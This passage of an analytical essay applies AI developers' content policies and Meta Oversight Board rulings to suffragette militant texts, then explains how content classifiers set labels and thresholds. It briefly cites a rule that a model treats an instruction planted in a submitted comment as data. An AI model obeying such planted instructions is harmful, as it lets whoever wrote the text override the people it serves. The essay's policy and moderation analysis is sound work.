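| Meta | Dangerous organisations | Only if linked to serious harm to people | Yes, for listed groups | Reporting, neutral discussion, condemnation | 2025 |
| YouTube | Incitement to violence | No, people only | No | Education, documentary, science, art | 2025 |
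| YouTube | Violent extremist organisations | Not specified | Yes | Education, documentary, science, art | 2025 |

### Anthropic's four clauses

The clause that fits the WSPU best is the ban on facilitating or promoting any act of violence or intimidation against "individuals, groups, animals, or property". It sets no minimum level of damage, so breaking one window to frighten a minister would presumably count, whereas UK terrorism law requires serious damage. The clause dates back to at least June 2024, when Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) took effect with identical wording.

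The ban on promoting violent extremism adds little to this on property. A neighbouring clause on organisations has changed more. In 2024 Anthropic told users not to "depict support" for organisations or individuals associated with violent extremism. Read literally, that would stop a novelist from writing about a heroine who joins the WSPU. Anthropic now forbids providing "material support" instead, a term from American terrorism law that means money, training and other practical help, so this clause would not prevent the novel.

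Anthropic's infrastructure clause covers power grids, water treatment, telecommunications, emergency services and transport, among other things. It uses only the verb "facilitate", so a user would break it by asking for help planning something like the bomb beside the Penistone reservoir, but not by writing admiringly about the bombers. The property clause might apply to such writing.

Praise alone is enough to break the civic-processes clause. Anthropic's examples of civic processes are voting systems, the counting of votes and the certification of results. The 1909 acid attack on ballot boxes in Bermondsey is a close match, so a literal reading of the policy would forbid a poem honouring the two women responsible. It is less clear whether "civic processes" includes the ordinary business of Parliament. If it does, the clause also covers the 1908 handbill about rushing the House of Commons.

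None of the four clauses makes an exception for history, education or journalism. It is more natural to read them in light of the policy's stated purpose, to stop uses that "create or contribute to real-world harm", than to assume that Anthropic deliberately ruled such exceptions out. An essay on Emmeline Pankhurst does not create or contribute to such harm. A strict reader could still infer that the omission was deliberate, because the policy's ban on impersonation exempts clearly disclosed parody, satire and fiction. A moderator in a hurry is also more likely to apply a written exception than one that has to be inferred.

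Anthropic also runs automatic safeguards that block some outputs. It tells users that a block "does not by itself indicate a violation", so if the answer to a student's question about suffragette bombs is blocked, the student has not necessarily broken a rule.

### A request to compile the 1913 index

Under the same policy, Anthropic forbids using Claude to "analyze or identify specific content to censor on behalf of a government organization". Home Office officials did something similar by hand in 1913, when they indexed seven issues of *The Suffragette*.

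If the officials wanted the list to suppress the paper, a request to compile it would clearly break this rule. They may instead have wanted it for a prosecution, and their lawyers could then say that they were gathering evidence rather than censoring. But the same section also bans making or suggesting decisions to investigate, charge or prosecute, and a list headed "Inciting to Crime" comes close to suggesting whom to charge.

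The officials' best argument would be the exception at the end of the section, which allows content moderation, journalism, and legal research and analysis by law enforcement agencies or courts. A neutral summary of each issue might qualify as legal analysis. But the exception applies only if nobody uses the work for a prohibited purpose, and the index was meant to pick out the criminal passages. The policy would therefore probably prohibit the request. It would also prohibit a present-day police unit from searching for posts in order to have them taken down.

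Whether the ban applies depends on who is asking and why. A historian could ask Claude to rebuild the index from the same seven issues to see what the officials had omitted. A printer like the National Labour Press, which wanted criminal articles left out, could ask for the same list, because a private firm deciding what to publish is moderating content. Anthropic can also relax its restrictions by contract for certain government customers if it thinks the remaining safeguards are adequate.

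OpenAI bars law enforcement and national security uses unless it has reviewed and approved them, so the Home Office could apply for permission.

### What OpenAI's models may write

OpenAI forbids its models to create content that "praises, endorses, or aids extremist agendas that promote violence". This is a "root" rule, which neither users nor businesses that build products on the models can switch off. OpenAI does allow "critical, discouraging, or factual discussions" of such agendas, from an objective point of view, in settings such as news reporting, historical analysis and education.

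In the rule's worked examples, the model may explain what the Islamic State group is but must refuse to write a pamphlet persuading young people to join it, even with a disclaimer. It may quote a line from a 1930s antisemitic leaflet if it labels the line as propaganda and explains the harm. Presenting the same line merely as a common slogan of the time is a violation, because historical context is not enough without critical commentary.

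That standard suits Nazi leaflets better than suffragette speeches. A teacher who asks for a rousing speech in the style of Emmeline Pankhurst doesn't want it to be critical or discouraging, and most historians of the movement write with some sympathy. If the WSPU had an extremist agenda, a model that applied the standard literally could not help with much ordinary teaching about it. OpenAI's examples all involve groups that almost everyone condemns, so they don't help to settle whether the WSPU had such an agenda.

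The rule on illicit behaviour avoids that problem because it does not mention extremism. It forbids helping with, encouraging or promoting illicit acts, whatever the motive. A request for a speech telling people to break shop windows tonight would violate it, however reasonable the cause.

A user's stated purpose can change how the model should respond. In OpenAI's examples, the model calculates the volume of a spherical bomb of a given radius and adds a warning, but refuses if the user wants the figure in order to buy enough explosive. If the purpose is unclear and no other rule applies, the model should usually assume good intentions and help without first interrogating the user.

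The rules are strictest for operational content. OpenAI tells the model not to give detailed, actionable steps for activities that could harm "people or property", and makes no exception for historical questions. Someone researching the campaign could learn that suffragettes used bombs, where they used them, and with what results, but not how to build one. The rule applies however old the method is, which is sensible because arson methods from 1913 would still work much as they did then.

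### Text that the user supplies

OpenAI lets its model transform text that the user has pasted in, for example by translating, paraphrasing, summarising or classifying it, or by correcting its grammar. It allows this because a model that could never output violent propaganda would be useless for translating it, cataloguing it or judging whether it breaks a rule, and because someone who already has a text gains little extra power to do harm from a translation of it. OpenAI mentions content moderation as a legitimate use.

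There are several limits:

- The user must supply the text itself. A title or a link is not enough.
- The model may not add new disallowed material or fill in missing parts.
- It may not correct or clarify instructions for a harmful act.
- A good cause, such as research, does not widen the exception.

An archivist could paste in the Albert Hall speech and ask a model to translate it into French or label each paragraph. Asking the model to continue the speech, or to rewrite it against a present-day government, would be asking for new material. The model could summarise a legible scan of the "Various Suggestions" paper that police seized in 1913, but it could not fill in words hidden by a stain if they were part of a method.

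The exception probably covers extremist text, but this is an inference. OpenAI applies it to "restricted" and "sensitive" content and reserves a third category, "prohibited" content, for sexual material involving minors. The rule on extremist agendas follows the heading for sensitive content, so it most likely belongs there. If extremist text is neither restricted nor sensitive content, the exception does not apply and the model would have to refuse even to translate it.

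Under OpenAI's rules, its models should treat quoted material as having no authority over them. In one example, a comment submitted to a spam filter includes a message to language models that it is not spam, and the model should mark it as spam anyway. A model should likewise treat Pankhurst's "break them" as evidence about the speech, not as an instruction to follow.

### What the policies do to peaceful campaigners

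OpenAI's usage policies are much shorter. They list forbidden purposes, including terrorism or violence, illicit activities, and the destruction of another's property, with almost no explanation. They state no exception for historical or educational use. However, OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says that the company aims to allow neutral questions about violence asked for factual, historical, educational or preventive reasons, while leaving out operational detail. Staff review flagged conversations in context because automated systems may miss "intent or nuance".

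The list also bars political campaigning and lobbying. Read literally, it would stop Millicent Fawcett's law-abiding suffragists from using ChatGPT to draft letters to MPs. The *Model Spec* is looser and lets the model write a persuasive speech for a broad audience. It forbids content designed to manipulate a particular group, and one of its examples is a set of posts stirring up anti-government feeling among 18-to-25-year-olds in Great Britain by playing on their money worries. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which presented an earlier edition, encouraged thoughtful answers to politically sensitive questions, provided that the model promoted no particular agenda.

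In 2024 Anthropic forbade users to promote any political "candidate, party, issue or position", which covered even peaceful campaigning for women's suffrage. According to Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025), users complained that the ban got in the way of policy research, civic education and political writing. From 15 September 2025 the company limited it to uses that deceive, disrupt democratic processes or target voters.

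This change matters for any comparison with the suffragettes. If a policy bans all campaigning, the same rule applies to a petition and a call for arson, at least under that clause, and people with a grievance have one fewer peaceful tool.

### Google, Meta and YouTube

Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy bars users from generating or distributing content that "facilitates" violent extremism, terrorism, illegal activities, or violence and its incitement. It does not mention praise. Google may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or where the benefit to the public substantially outweighs the harm. These exceptions are at Google's discretion, but they are the broadest written into any of the developers' usage policies. Like OpenAI, Google has separate guidelines for what its own app should write, and those for Gemini aim to keep out instructions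 and encouragement for dangerous acts.

Meta covers the subject in three standards. The one on violence and incitement deals mainly with threats to people, graded by how badly someone might get hurt. It also covers threats to enter certain places by force, such as polling stations. A separate standard on promoting crime bars users from calling for vandalism or publicising vandalism that they or their associates have committed. The ban on publicising it would have been a problem for *The Suffragette* every week. Users may still argue that an act should be legal.

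Meta's third standard works more like proscription. The company keeps a list of dangerous organisations, which it does not publish in full, and removes "glorification" of those in the top tier. Its definition of glorification is unusually broad because it includes claiming that a group's violence is morally or politically justified. If the WSPU were on the list, most moral defences of its militancy would count as glorification. Under Meta's definition of a terrorist group, damage to property matters only if it is linked to death or serious harm to civilians, so the injuries to postmen in Dundee would be a stronger reason to list the WSPU than the burning of mansions.

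YouTube's rule on incitement protects individuals and defined groups of people, but not property. Its rule on violent extremist organisations bans praising them or recruiting for them, and the company decides which groups count partly by consulting governments' lists. YouTube allows educational and documentary material but expects the video itself to include the context.

### Words without definitions

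Anthropic's policy, the *Model Spec* and Google's policy do not define "extremism", and OpenAI's usage policies do not use the word. Borrowing a definition from elsewhere can change how suffragette propaganda is judged. The UK government's non-statutory definition of March 2024 covers ideologies based on violence, hatred or intolerance that aim to destroy other people's rights or to overturn liberal democracy. The WSPU wanted its members to have a right that men already had. It used extreme methods for a moderate demand, and the developers' policies do not make clear whether "extremism" refers to methods or demands.

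"Promote" is the most important word in Anthropic's property clause, and it is also undefined. It could mean only urging people to act, or it could include praising an act afterwards. The narrower meaning is slightly better supported. Anthropic uses "glorify" separately in two other clauses, one of which forbids users to "promote, trivialize, or glorify" graphic violence, and "glorify" would be redundant there if "promote" already included praise. But companies draft these lists less carefully than Parliament drafts statutes, and their words often overlap.

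None of the three developers defines "violence". Anthropic's wording implies that violence can target property, but the *Model Spec*'s does not, so it is unclear whether praise for burning an empty house counts as praise for violence. This matters less for incitement, which the rule on illicit behaviour covers anyway. Meta comes closest to a definition with its grades of severity, which concern injury to people.

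### How the Oversight Board reads a quoted call to violence

The Oversight Board, a panel of outside experts that Meta created to review its moderation decisions, has had to settle such questions case by case. Its best-known ruling on a historical text, from November 2022, concerned a Facebook post that a user in Latvia had made that April. The user posted a photograph of what appeared to be a body in Bucha, a Ukrainian town that Russian troops had occupied, and compared the Russian army with the Nazis. The post ended with lines from "Kill him!", a 1942 poem in which the Soviet writer Konstantin Simonov tells readers to kill fascists.

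Meta removed the post as hate speech, restored it after the Board took up the case, and later put a warning screen over the photograph. The Board overturned both the removal and the screen. It thought the user was quoting the poem to describe a state of mind and to warn that the cycle of violence could repeat itself, not to urge anyone to kill Russians. It asked Meta to state publicly that it allows warnings and neutral references to a possible outcome.

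The Board relied on the argument surrounding the poem. The poem's age did not settle the case, because the user had applied it to a war that was still going on. The Board might well have ruled against the same lines if they had been posted with only a photograph of a Russian conscript. A quotation from Broken Pane posted without any surrounding argument has the same weakness.

The Board has also read other alarming words in context. In January 2021 it restored a post with a quotation attributed to Joseph Goebbels because the user was criticising an American president rather than supporting Nazism. Two years later it protected an Iranian protest slogan that literally wishes death on the Supreme Leader, since protesters use it to mean roughly "down with". In a 2021 case about Abdullah Öcalan, the jailed founder of the Kurdish militant group PKK, the Board held that users may discuss a prisoner's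 conditions without supporting his organisation. Meta had written guidance saying so but lost track of it for three years. Officials in 1913 did not make this distinction either, and listed prison news as incitement.

The Board is less tolerant when a post urges people to act at a particular place. On 3 January 2023 a Brazilian user posted a video calling on people to besiege the country's main government buildings, with an image of a fire outside them. Moderators repeatedly left it up. Rioters stormed the buildings five days later, and that June the Board ruled that Meta should have removed the video.

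In April 2025, Meta's Oversight Board ruled on the post whose argument comes closest to the WSPU's. During the riots in Britain the previous summer, a Facebook user had called for people to smash mosques and set fire to buildings where migrants lived. The user admitted that rioters had damaged property and hurt police officers, but argued that the authorities would not listen otherwise. The Board overturned Meta's decision to leave the post up and recommended that Meta make clear in its rule on incitement that it prohibits severe threats against places as well as people.

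## Judging seven passages under the rules

The Oversight Board published its ruling on the Latvian post seven months after the user wrote the post. An ordinary reviewer has far less time and many more texts to judge, so needs a procedure short enough to use every time and specific enough for a colleague to repeat.

### Six questions

Two reviewers should write down their answers to the same six questions before they discuss a passage:

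1. Who is speaking, and who is the audience?
2. What does the passage do? It may justify, urge, threaten, celebrate, report, raise money or give practical help. Reviewers list everything that applies, with the main one first.
3. What is the target: a person, property or infrastructure?
4. Does the passage contain a method, a place, a time or anything else that would help someone reach the target?
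5. Does it urge someone reading it now to act?
6. What does the user want done with the text?

Reviewers should check whether a passage gives practical help before they ask whether it urges action, because the rules on practical help apply even to a text that urges nothing. They should ask about the user last, because that answer can change while the passage stays the same.

Two MPs described the Albert Hall speech differently when they asked McKenna about it on 21 October 1912, four days after Pankhurst gave it. According to Hansard (1912), Harry Barnston complained of a speech "openly advocating window smashing", while Lord Robert Cecil said that Pankhurst had "urged her hearers to break windows". Under the definitions given earlier, Barnston was describing advocacy and Cecil incitement. They agreed about the speaker, the audience and the target, so they could have settled the difference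 by rereading a few lines of the speech. Cecil's description is better because Pankhurst told her listeners to break windows.

When two reviewers each answer the five questions about the text for all seven test passages, they produce 35 pairs of answers. If nearly all the pairs match and the reviewers still reach opposite verdicts, they probably disagree about what the rule means, and rereading the passages will not help.

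Reviewers also need to work from the same text, because versions of the speech differ. In Speaking While Female's *Great Albert Hall*, which takes its text from a 1999 collection of militant speeches, Pankhurst tells the women to put aside fear and "Go and buy your hammer". The clause about breaking windows runs into the next, about attacking property further, and a single order, "do so", covers both. An extract from her memoir on Quotewise, a quotation website, has the blunter "break them" but doesn't mention a hammer. Both versions call for property damage. But the Royal Albert Hall's catalogue gives the ending as a call to rebellion and a promise to "accept the responsibility for everything you do", and a reviewer who saw only those lines could not identify a target.

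### The seven verdicts

Three rules cover a reasonable range of strictness: the UK emulation test for praise, Anthropic's clause on violence or intimidation against property, and OpenAI's ban on praising, endorsing or aiding extremist agendas that promote violence.

The same words can get different verdicts in different uses, so the table assumes throughout that the WSPU is campaigning today, that a member asks a model for a text equivalent to each passage, and that the WSPU publishes the result to the same kind of audience. The verdicts are the author's readings of the published wording, not rulings by the companies, and no court has applied the emulation test to these passages.

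| Passage | UK emulation test | Anthropic's property clause | OpenAI's rule, if the WSPU's agenda is extremist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken Pane | Met, if the damage is serious | Breaks it | Breaks it |
| Albert Hall | Not needed, because the encouragement is direct | Breaks it | Breaks it |
| Hartford | Not met | Probably allowed | Breaks it |
| Front Page | Probably met | Unclear | Breaks it |
| Right to Rebel | Not met if it only argues | Probably allowed if it only argues | Breaks it if it defends militancy |
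| Attack Report | Not met | Allowed | Allowed |
| Defence Fund | Not met | Allowed | Probably allowed |

If a history teacher reprinted the passages with dates and notes, none would violate the UK rules, and none should count as a violation of Anthropic's.

The emulation test usually depends on what an audience would infer, and Broken Pane leaves little to infer. In the transcript from Speaking While Female, Pankhurst proposes to thank the stone-throwers by "imitating, at the earliest opportunity, their excellent example". Her argument also helps the prosecution on whether broken windows are serious enough damage, because she wanted the next protest to be as large as possible and so was asking for far more broken glass than one woman could produce.

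She gave no time or place in the speech, but a reviewer may have other documents. The National Archives describes an invitation that Pankhurst sent out for the March 1912 protests, which survives among records seized as evidence. An invitation normally gives a time and place, so a reviewer who has both documents should judge them together.

The sentence in the Albert Hall passage about buying a hammer is incitement but not facilitation. Facilitation includes help with materials, and a hammer is a material. But telling people to buy one gives them no practical help, because everyone knows that hammers break glass. It would have been facilitation too if she had named a shop where a sympathiser was handing them out.

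In the same speech she promised never to "recklessly endanger human life", then said that the WSPU would strike the enemy through property. Her promise makes no difference under Anthropic's clause, which explicitly covers property. It would matter under a rule that protected only people.

The verdict on the Hartford speech depends mostly on its audience. Few of the Americans listening to Pankhurst could have joined the campaign, so they had little reason to infer that they should break windows. If she had made the same case to WSPU members in London, the speech would have come much closer to meeting the emulation test. It probably does not break Anthropic's clause if "promote" means urging people to act, but it does if the word also covers defending an act afterwards. The speech is more likely to break OpenAI's rule, which includes "endorses", because Pankhurst plainly endorsed what her followers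 were doing.

Front Page is the hardest of the seven to judge. In The National Archives' transcript, it praises the militant women for giving up "all thought of self" and for not fearing prison or death. The defence would say that the page celebrates endurance, which is lawful, and mentions no particular attack. But a reader could follow the example only by first doing something that led to prison, and the page opens by announcing that the law can no longer protect property. It appeared in the WSPU's official newspaper a month after the bomb at Lloyd George's house, and a regular subscriber would probably have understood that the editor wanted the kind of courage needed to attack property.

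Two careful reviewers could still disagree about whether the page is threatening as well as celebratory. This matters under Anthropic's clause, which covers intimidation as well as violence. A shopkeeper who read that the law could not protect his property might reasonably feel intimidated. But the page contains no demand on him and no reference to a particular shop, so "unclear" is a better verdict than "breaks it".

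The verdict on "Right to Rebel" is conditional because the title could belong to an essay on John Locke or to a call to burn houses. If the article contains even one sentence urging readers to destroy property, it would fall into the same category as the Albert Hall speech.

The table lists Attack Report as allowed even though its tone is partisan. The Suffragette calls the Birmingham events a protest against "torture", describing the militants' motive in their own language. But the paragraph praises nobody, and it ends with the arrests and fines. OpenAI describes the discussions it allows as objective, and this paragraph is not quite objective, but its partisan wording does not amount to the praise, endorsement or aid that the rule forbids.

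Defence Fund asks for money to pay lawyers. It neither celebrates an attack nor calls for another, so the emulation test and the property clause don't apply. The terms that might cover it are "aids" in OpenAI's rule and "material support" in a neighbouring clause of Anthropic's. But money for a barrister helps an accused person answer a charge, and calling that aiding an agenda is a stretch. The argument would be stronger if the money went into the WSPU's general fund and only some of it reached a lawyer.

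### Whether the WSPU's agenda was extremist

The verdicts in the table's last column depend on whether the WSPU's agenda was extremist. If it was, five of the seven passages break OpenAI's rule, and if it was not, none do. The five include Right to Rebel, on the assumption that it defends militancy. The uncertainty about the WSPU's agenda affects more verdicts than any other in the table.

OpenAI forbids content that supports "extremist agendas that promote violence". If promoting violence were enough to make an agenda extremist, the word "extremist" would be redundant. This suggests that an agenda must also be extreme in some other way, most naturally in its aims. Women's suffrage was not an extreme aim even in 1912, when many MPs said they supported it.

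However, an agenda can be a programme of action as well as a list of demands, and by early 1913 the WSPU's programme was largely arson and bombing. The drafter may also have used "extremist agendas that promote violence" as a single familiar phrase, without intending two separate tests. The reading based on aims is slightly better, but it would be unwise to base a moderation system on it.

Under that reading, OpenAI's separate rule on illicit behaviour still forbids Broken Pane and Albert Hall, because it covers encouraging people to break windows, whatever the motive. The reading makes a practical difference for the texts that defend or celebrate militancy without telling anyone to take part, which are Hartford, Front Page and, if it stops at argument, Right to Rebel.

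### Six requests about the Albert Hall speech

So far the use has stayed fixed and the passage has changed. The next table keeps the passage fixed and changes the request.

| Request | Verdict | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Quote it | Allowed | It is a historical source |
| Translate it | Allowed | OpenAI's exception for text the user supplies |
| Explain it | Allowed | Factual discussion of history |
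| Write a new speech in Pankhurst's voice, set in 1912 | Probably allowed if labelled as fiction | OpenAI's rule on extremist agendas is the main obstacle |
| Rewrite it for a present-day campaign | Forbidden if it urges damage | The audience can now act on it |
| Add practical advice | Forbidden in any setting | The rules on facilitation |

OpenAI's rules make quoting a speech slightly more awkward than translating one. The exception for pasted text covers a student who pastes in the Albert Hall speech and asks for a French translation. On a strict reading, it does not cover one who asks the model to recite the English from memory. This rarely matters, because OpenAI also allows factual discussion of history. Accuracy is a better reason to paste the text. Several versions are in circulation, and a model working from memory may blend them, so a student could quote a sentence that Pankhurst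 never said.

A translation can still break the rules if the user reveals a bad purpose. For example, someone might want the speech in Spanish for a leaflet to hand out before a demonstration at a bank. The words would all be Pankhurst's, but the leaflet would urge present-day readers to act. Anthropic's property clause and OpenAI's rule on illicit behaviour would both apply.

An explanation can be sympathetic. It can set out why Pankhurst thought governments cared more about property than lives, and conclude that she was right about the Liberal government. It can also describe the friendly critics she was answering, who had written to ask her to restrain her members. Anthropic's clause would apply only if the explanation recommended the same tactics to the reader.

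The new speech set in 1912 is the first request on which the rules differ. It easily passes the UK test because it addresses an audience in 1912, and a reader who knows it is a period piece will not infer that anyone should break windows now. Anthropic's property clause could cover the speech if read without regard to the clause's purpose, since the character speaking promotes damage. A reading that considers the policy's aim of preventing real-world harm would allow it.

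The label matters because Anthropic's ban on impersonation exempts fiction only when the user clearly discloses that it is fiction. A user who planned to pass the invented Pankhurst speech off as a lost manuscript would break that rule even if the speech called only for a petition.

OpenAI's rule is the main obstacle because the model would be writing new praise for militancy, which the exception for pasted text does not cover. If the WSPU's agenda was extremist, the rule read literally forbids the speech. Otherwise, the rule on illicit behaviour still has to be considered, but a speech addressed to a crowd in 1912 does not encourage anyone living to commit a crime.

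A reviewer can check whether the period setting is genuine by taking out the names and dates. A speech about Asquith, the Conciliation Bill and force-feeding in Holloway would stop making sense without them. But if a speech still works as a general appeal to smash the windows of a government that will not listen, the user could read it out tomorrow, and putting a period date at the top does little to prevent that.

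Rewriting the speech for a present-day campaign changes the verdict under every rule, even if the user alters only the names, because the speech now has an audience that can act and a target that exists. The UK offence of encouraging terrorism applies if the damage would be serious; otherwise, the Serious Crime Act applies. Anthropic's property clause forbids the rewrite outright. OpenAI's rule on illicit behaviour also forbids it, whether or not the campaign is extremist.

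A rewrite that kept her anger and her by-election campaign but left out the hammer and asked people to vote a minister out would break none of the three rules, because it would not urge damage. It might still break the ban on political campaigning in OpenAI's usage policies, which is unrelated to violence.

If the speech includes practical advice, different rules apply. The UK offences covering publications and information useful to terrorists replace the emulation test. The relevant word in Anthropic's policy becomes "facilitate", and OpenAI's rule against detailed steps for harming people or property applies. Putting the advice in a story set in 1912 does not change this, because a reader could still use it. The rest of the speech is judged as before, so the model can write it without the advice.

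### The dockyard scheme as a contrast

The letter to Flora Drummond about a scheme for damaging a dockyard fails the test that the Albert Hall passage passes. According to The Spectator, the letter covered the expected damage, the cost of materials and the labour required. The sender wrote privately to an organiser who could act on the scheme, and the target was infrastructure. Whether the letter urged Drummond to do anything hardly matters, because its contents were meant to help carry out the scheme.

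A reviewer can see the difference between the Albert Hall passage and the dockyard letter by deleting every political sentence. The Albert Hall passage would be reduced to a few remarks about hammers and by-elections, which would be no practical help to a burglar, while the letter would lose almost nothing. The rules that fit the letter are therefore those on facilitation and infrastructure, and a review should start there rather than with the emulation test or the rule on extremist agendas. Anthropic's infrastructure section also forbids interfering with "military bases and related infrastructure", which would cover a naval dockyard.

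The answers to the six requests are different for this letter. Explaining it is acceptable. The Spectator did so in May 1913, telling readers that the scheme existed and roughly what it would cost, though the magazine could only guess at the materials. Quoting the letter in full could give readers any method it contained. OpenAI would let a model translate a copy the user pasted in, but not repair or clarify any instructions in it. Anthropic has no such written exception, so a reviewer would have to judge whether the translation was likely to help anyone carry out an attack. Setting the letter in a novel doesn't change these judgments, and updating it for a modern dockyard is forbidden.

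Another of the seized papers proposed that a woman should apply for an office job in a public building so that she could pass the police without suspicion. A reviewer looking for dangerous objects could more easily miss this paper because it mentions no weapon or damage. The question about method also covers anything that would help someone reach the target, so that reviewers catch details about access like these.

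The Spectator's account of a new WSPU branch called the "Young Hot Bloods" sounds much more alarming. Its members were to be unmarried and ready for any militant action. The account is evidence of how the WSPU organised people for attacks, but it would not help anyone carry one out.

### Where human reviewers are likely to go wrong

The vocabulary of a newspaper like *The Suffragette* makes it easy to mistake a report for praise. In the issue of 25 July 1913, an item headed "Another Victory for Militancy" reports that women at the Army Clothing Factory in Pimlico went on strike against a pay cut until the government withdrew it. A hurried reviewer could file the headline under glorification of arson. However, *The Suffragette* gave part of the credit to the government's fear of "Suffragist militants", and this claim that militancy works belongs under justification.

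In the same issue the editors reported that Ramsay MacDonald had told an audience at Morpeth that workers must "arm with 13.5in. guns". They quoted him to ask why nobody had arrested him, and they had no doubt that he was safe from prosecution because he was a man. The editors were complaining about unequal treatment, so a reviewer would be wrong to mark the quotation as the newspaper's own incitement.

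A reviewer should ask where a fund's money goes before deciding what it supports. A legal defence fund is also easy to mistake for support for violence, especially given the title of the officials' index on The National Archives' site. When police rearrested Pankhurst at the London Pavilion that July, the audience gave £300 to the WSPU's funds. The WSPU could spend that money on anything, so the donation needs more scrutiny than a payment to a solicitor. If the WSPU were a proscribed organisation, an appeal for its general funds could be a crime even if it didn't mention an attack.

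Reviewers can also be too lenient with old words. On 21 March 1913 The Suffragette (1913) printed lines from "The Present Crisis", a poem that James Russell Lowell had written in the 1840s, including "New occasions teach new duties". The lines were harmless in a library, but in the official newspaper of an organisation that was setting fire to houses, they implied that breaking with old rules might be the reader's duty. They are too general to count as incitement alone, but the editors clearly chose them for a purpose. Anyone who prints Broken Pane on a campaign leaflet today is likewise using old words to make a new call to act, so the reviewer should consider when a text is used as well as when it was written.

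The opposite error is to refuse a whole document because of one passage. In the Albert Hall speech, the passage from the hammer to the last "do so" is about 150 words out of more than 2,000. The rest covers the split with the Pethick-Lawrences, the Labour Party's failure to oppose the government, assaults on women protesters in Wales, and the promise about human life. A student who could not get the speech would lose Pankhurst's account of the limits she set, as well as the sentence that makes her promise hard to believe.

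Pankhurst also condemned the sexual exploitation of two children she had met. Her account is brief and not graphic. A reviewer who reacted to the subject alone might refuse the speech under a child safety rule, which is unrelated to militancy and was never meant to stop people condemning abuse.

Even the prosecutors' officials, whose standard for "inciting to crime" was loose, applied it to individual passages and not to the whole issue. They marked five entries in the issue of 25 July, which ran to more than twenty pages and included advertisements for coal, luggage and nail polish.

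### Responses short of refusal

A model should refuse a request for attack instructions, but refusal is a poor answer to most of the other requests. OpenAI's *Model Spec* mentions "safe completion" as an alternative, which in practice means giving the safe part of an answer and leaving out the rest. OpenAI also tells a model to say openly when it can't carry out an instruction, and then to attempt the remaining ones. A model should do the same when only part of a request about a suffragette speech is safe to answer, telling the user what it left out and why.

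When a passage is quoted, the most useful response is usually to add the date, the speaker, the audience and a sentence on what happened next. Readers learn more about the danger of the speech from a note that WSPU members broke windows across the West End a week after *Votes for Women* printed Broken Pane than from a warning label alone. Such a note also makes the reprint harder to mistake for a current appeal.

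When a document describes a method of attack, an archivist or a model can summarise it at a safe level of detail. The Spectator's paragraph on the dockyard scheme is a good example. A historian can learn from it what the prosecutors thought they had found, but someone studying how practical the plan was would need access to the original under an archive's rules.

Requests for fiction call for small changes more often than a refusal. The model can label the speech as invented, tie it closely to the events of 1912 and leave out anything that would work as advice. For a present-day rewrite, it can offer a speech that keeps the grievance and the urgency but asks people to march, strike lawfully or vote. Some users will reject this because they wanted the call to break windows. The WSPU rejected a similar offer from a printer, the National Labour Press, in 1913, but both offers are reasonable.

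A person who asks for "a speech like Pankhurst's about breaking windows" could be a drama student or an organiser. The model can ask where the speech is set, which would often make the purpose clear. If it doesn't ask, it can set the speech in 1912 by default, which gives the drama student what she needs but is of little use to the organiser.

Anthropic says it may also respond to a suspected violation by warning the user or by throttling, limiting, suspending or terminating their access. A student who pastes in the Albert Hall passage and asks for a translation deserves none of these. Someone who asks for a present-day version might get a warning the first time. If the same person then asks which of a company's buildings has no night watchman, the earlier request looks more suspicious, and a reviewer has good reason to suspend the account even before deciding what "promote" means.

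## How a content classifier reaches a verdict

A content classifier works only from the text that a company's software passes to it and whatever its developers have included about the rule in its training or instructions. Unlike a human reviewer, it can't ask a colleague what "promote" means or look up the user's other messages. It returns a label, usually with a score, and the software acts on the result.

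### From a written rule to an action

Developers first turn a policy into a set of labels. MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, set out twelve hazard categories in *AILuminate* (2025). Under the categories for violent and nonviolent crimes, a chatbot's response may describe a crime but may not "enable, encourage, or endorse" it.

People then apply the labels to examples, and they need guidance for the difficult ones. MLCommons tells its annotators to judge the chatbot's response rather than the user's prompt, and to assume benign intent when a text is truly ambiguous. Its rules allow a fictional character to encourage a robbery. They also allow quoting hateful views for education, but state that exception only for hate. Neither exception covers a reprint of the Albert Hall speech, because Pankhurst was a real person and wasn't expressing hatred. Annotators might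 disagree about whether the reprint merely describes a crime.

*OpenGuardrails* (2025), a paper on a moderation platform, attributes unreliable evaluations of guard models partly to inconsistent labelling criteria in public datasets.

Some developers generate their examples instead of collecting them. For *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), Astroware AI divided its safety rules into 2,940 subcategories and generated examples for each. Every harmful subcategory has a harmless counterpart with the same topic and vocabulary but a different intent. The entry for arson lists words such as "accelerant" and names fire investigation among the legitimate uses a classifier could most easily confuse with arson.

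Training adjusts the model until its labels match those on the examples. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) says that a classifier trained this way "never actually sees the safety policy". It has to infer the rule from what the flagged examples have in common. If most of the examples that mention burned houses are threats, it may learn to treat any mention of a burned house as a sign of a threat.

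A classifier's score often comes from the probability that the model assigns to its first token (a word or part of a word). Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B*, a catalogue page for one of Meta's guard models, says developers use this probability as the score for "unsafe". The score therefore reflects how strongly the model favours that label, not how much damage the text could do.

The company then chooses a threshold. If the score is a reliable estimate of the chance that a text breaks the rule, the best threshold depends only on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Let F be the harm done by blocking a permitted text and M the harm done by letting a violation through. Blocking a text with score s does (1 − s) × F harm on average, and allowing it does s × M, so the company should block the text when s is greater than F / (F + M).

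A chatbot company that thinks a missed violation is four times as bad as a false positive should set its threshold at 0.2. A library that thinks a false positive is four times as bad as a missed violation should set it at 0.8. If the Albert Hall speech scored 0.6, the company would block it and the library would show it, although both used the same classifier. But a raw token probability may be a poor estimate of the chance that a text breaks the rule. Perhaps only a third of the texts that score 0.6 do, and a company has to check this before it relies on these thresholds.

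Blocking is only one possible action. *HaloGuard 1.0* also mentions logging the text, asking the user to clarify, or passing the text to a larger model or a human reviewer. It leaves the choice to the application, and a company can choose different actions for different categories.

### Where three designs put a burned house

Llama Guard 4, which Meta released in 2025, uses a fixed set of fourteen categories, listed in *Llama Guard 4 12B* and based mostly on the MLCommons list. Arson and vandalism come under "Non-Violent Crimes", along with threats and intimidation. Terrorism comes under "Violent Crimes", but that category covers only violence toward people and animals. Burning an empty mansion would therefore fall under "Non-Violent Crimes", and so would praising the fire, because the definition includes responses that "endorse" such crimes.

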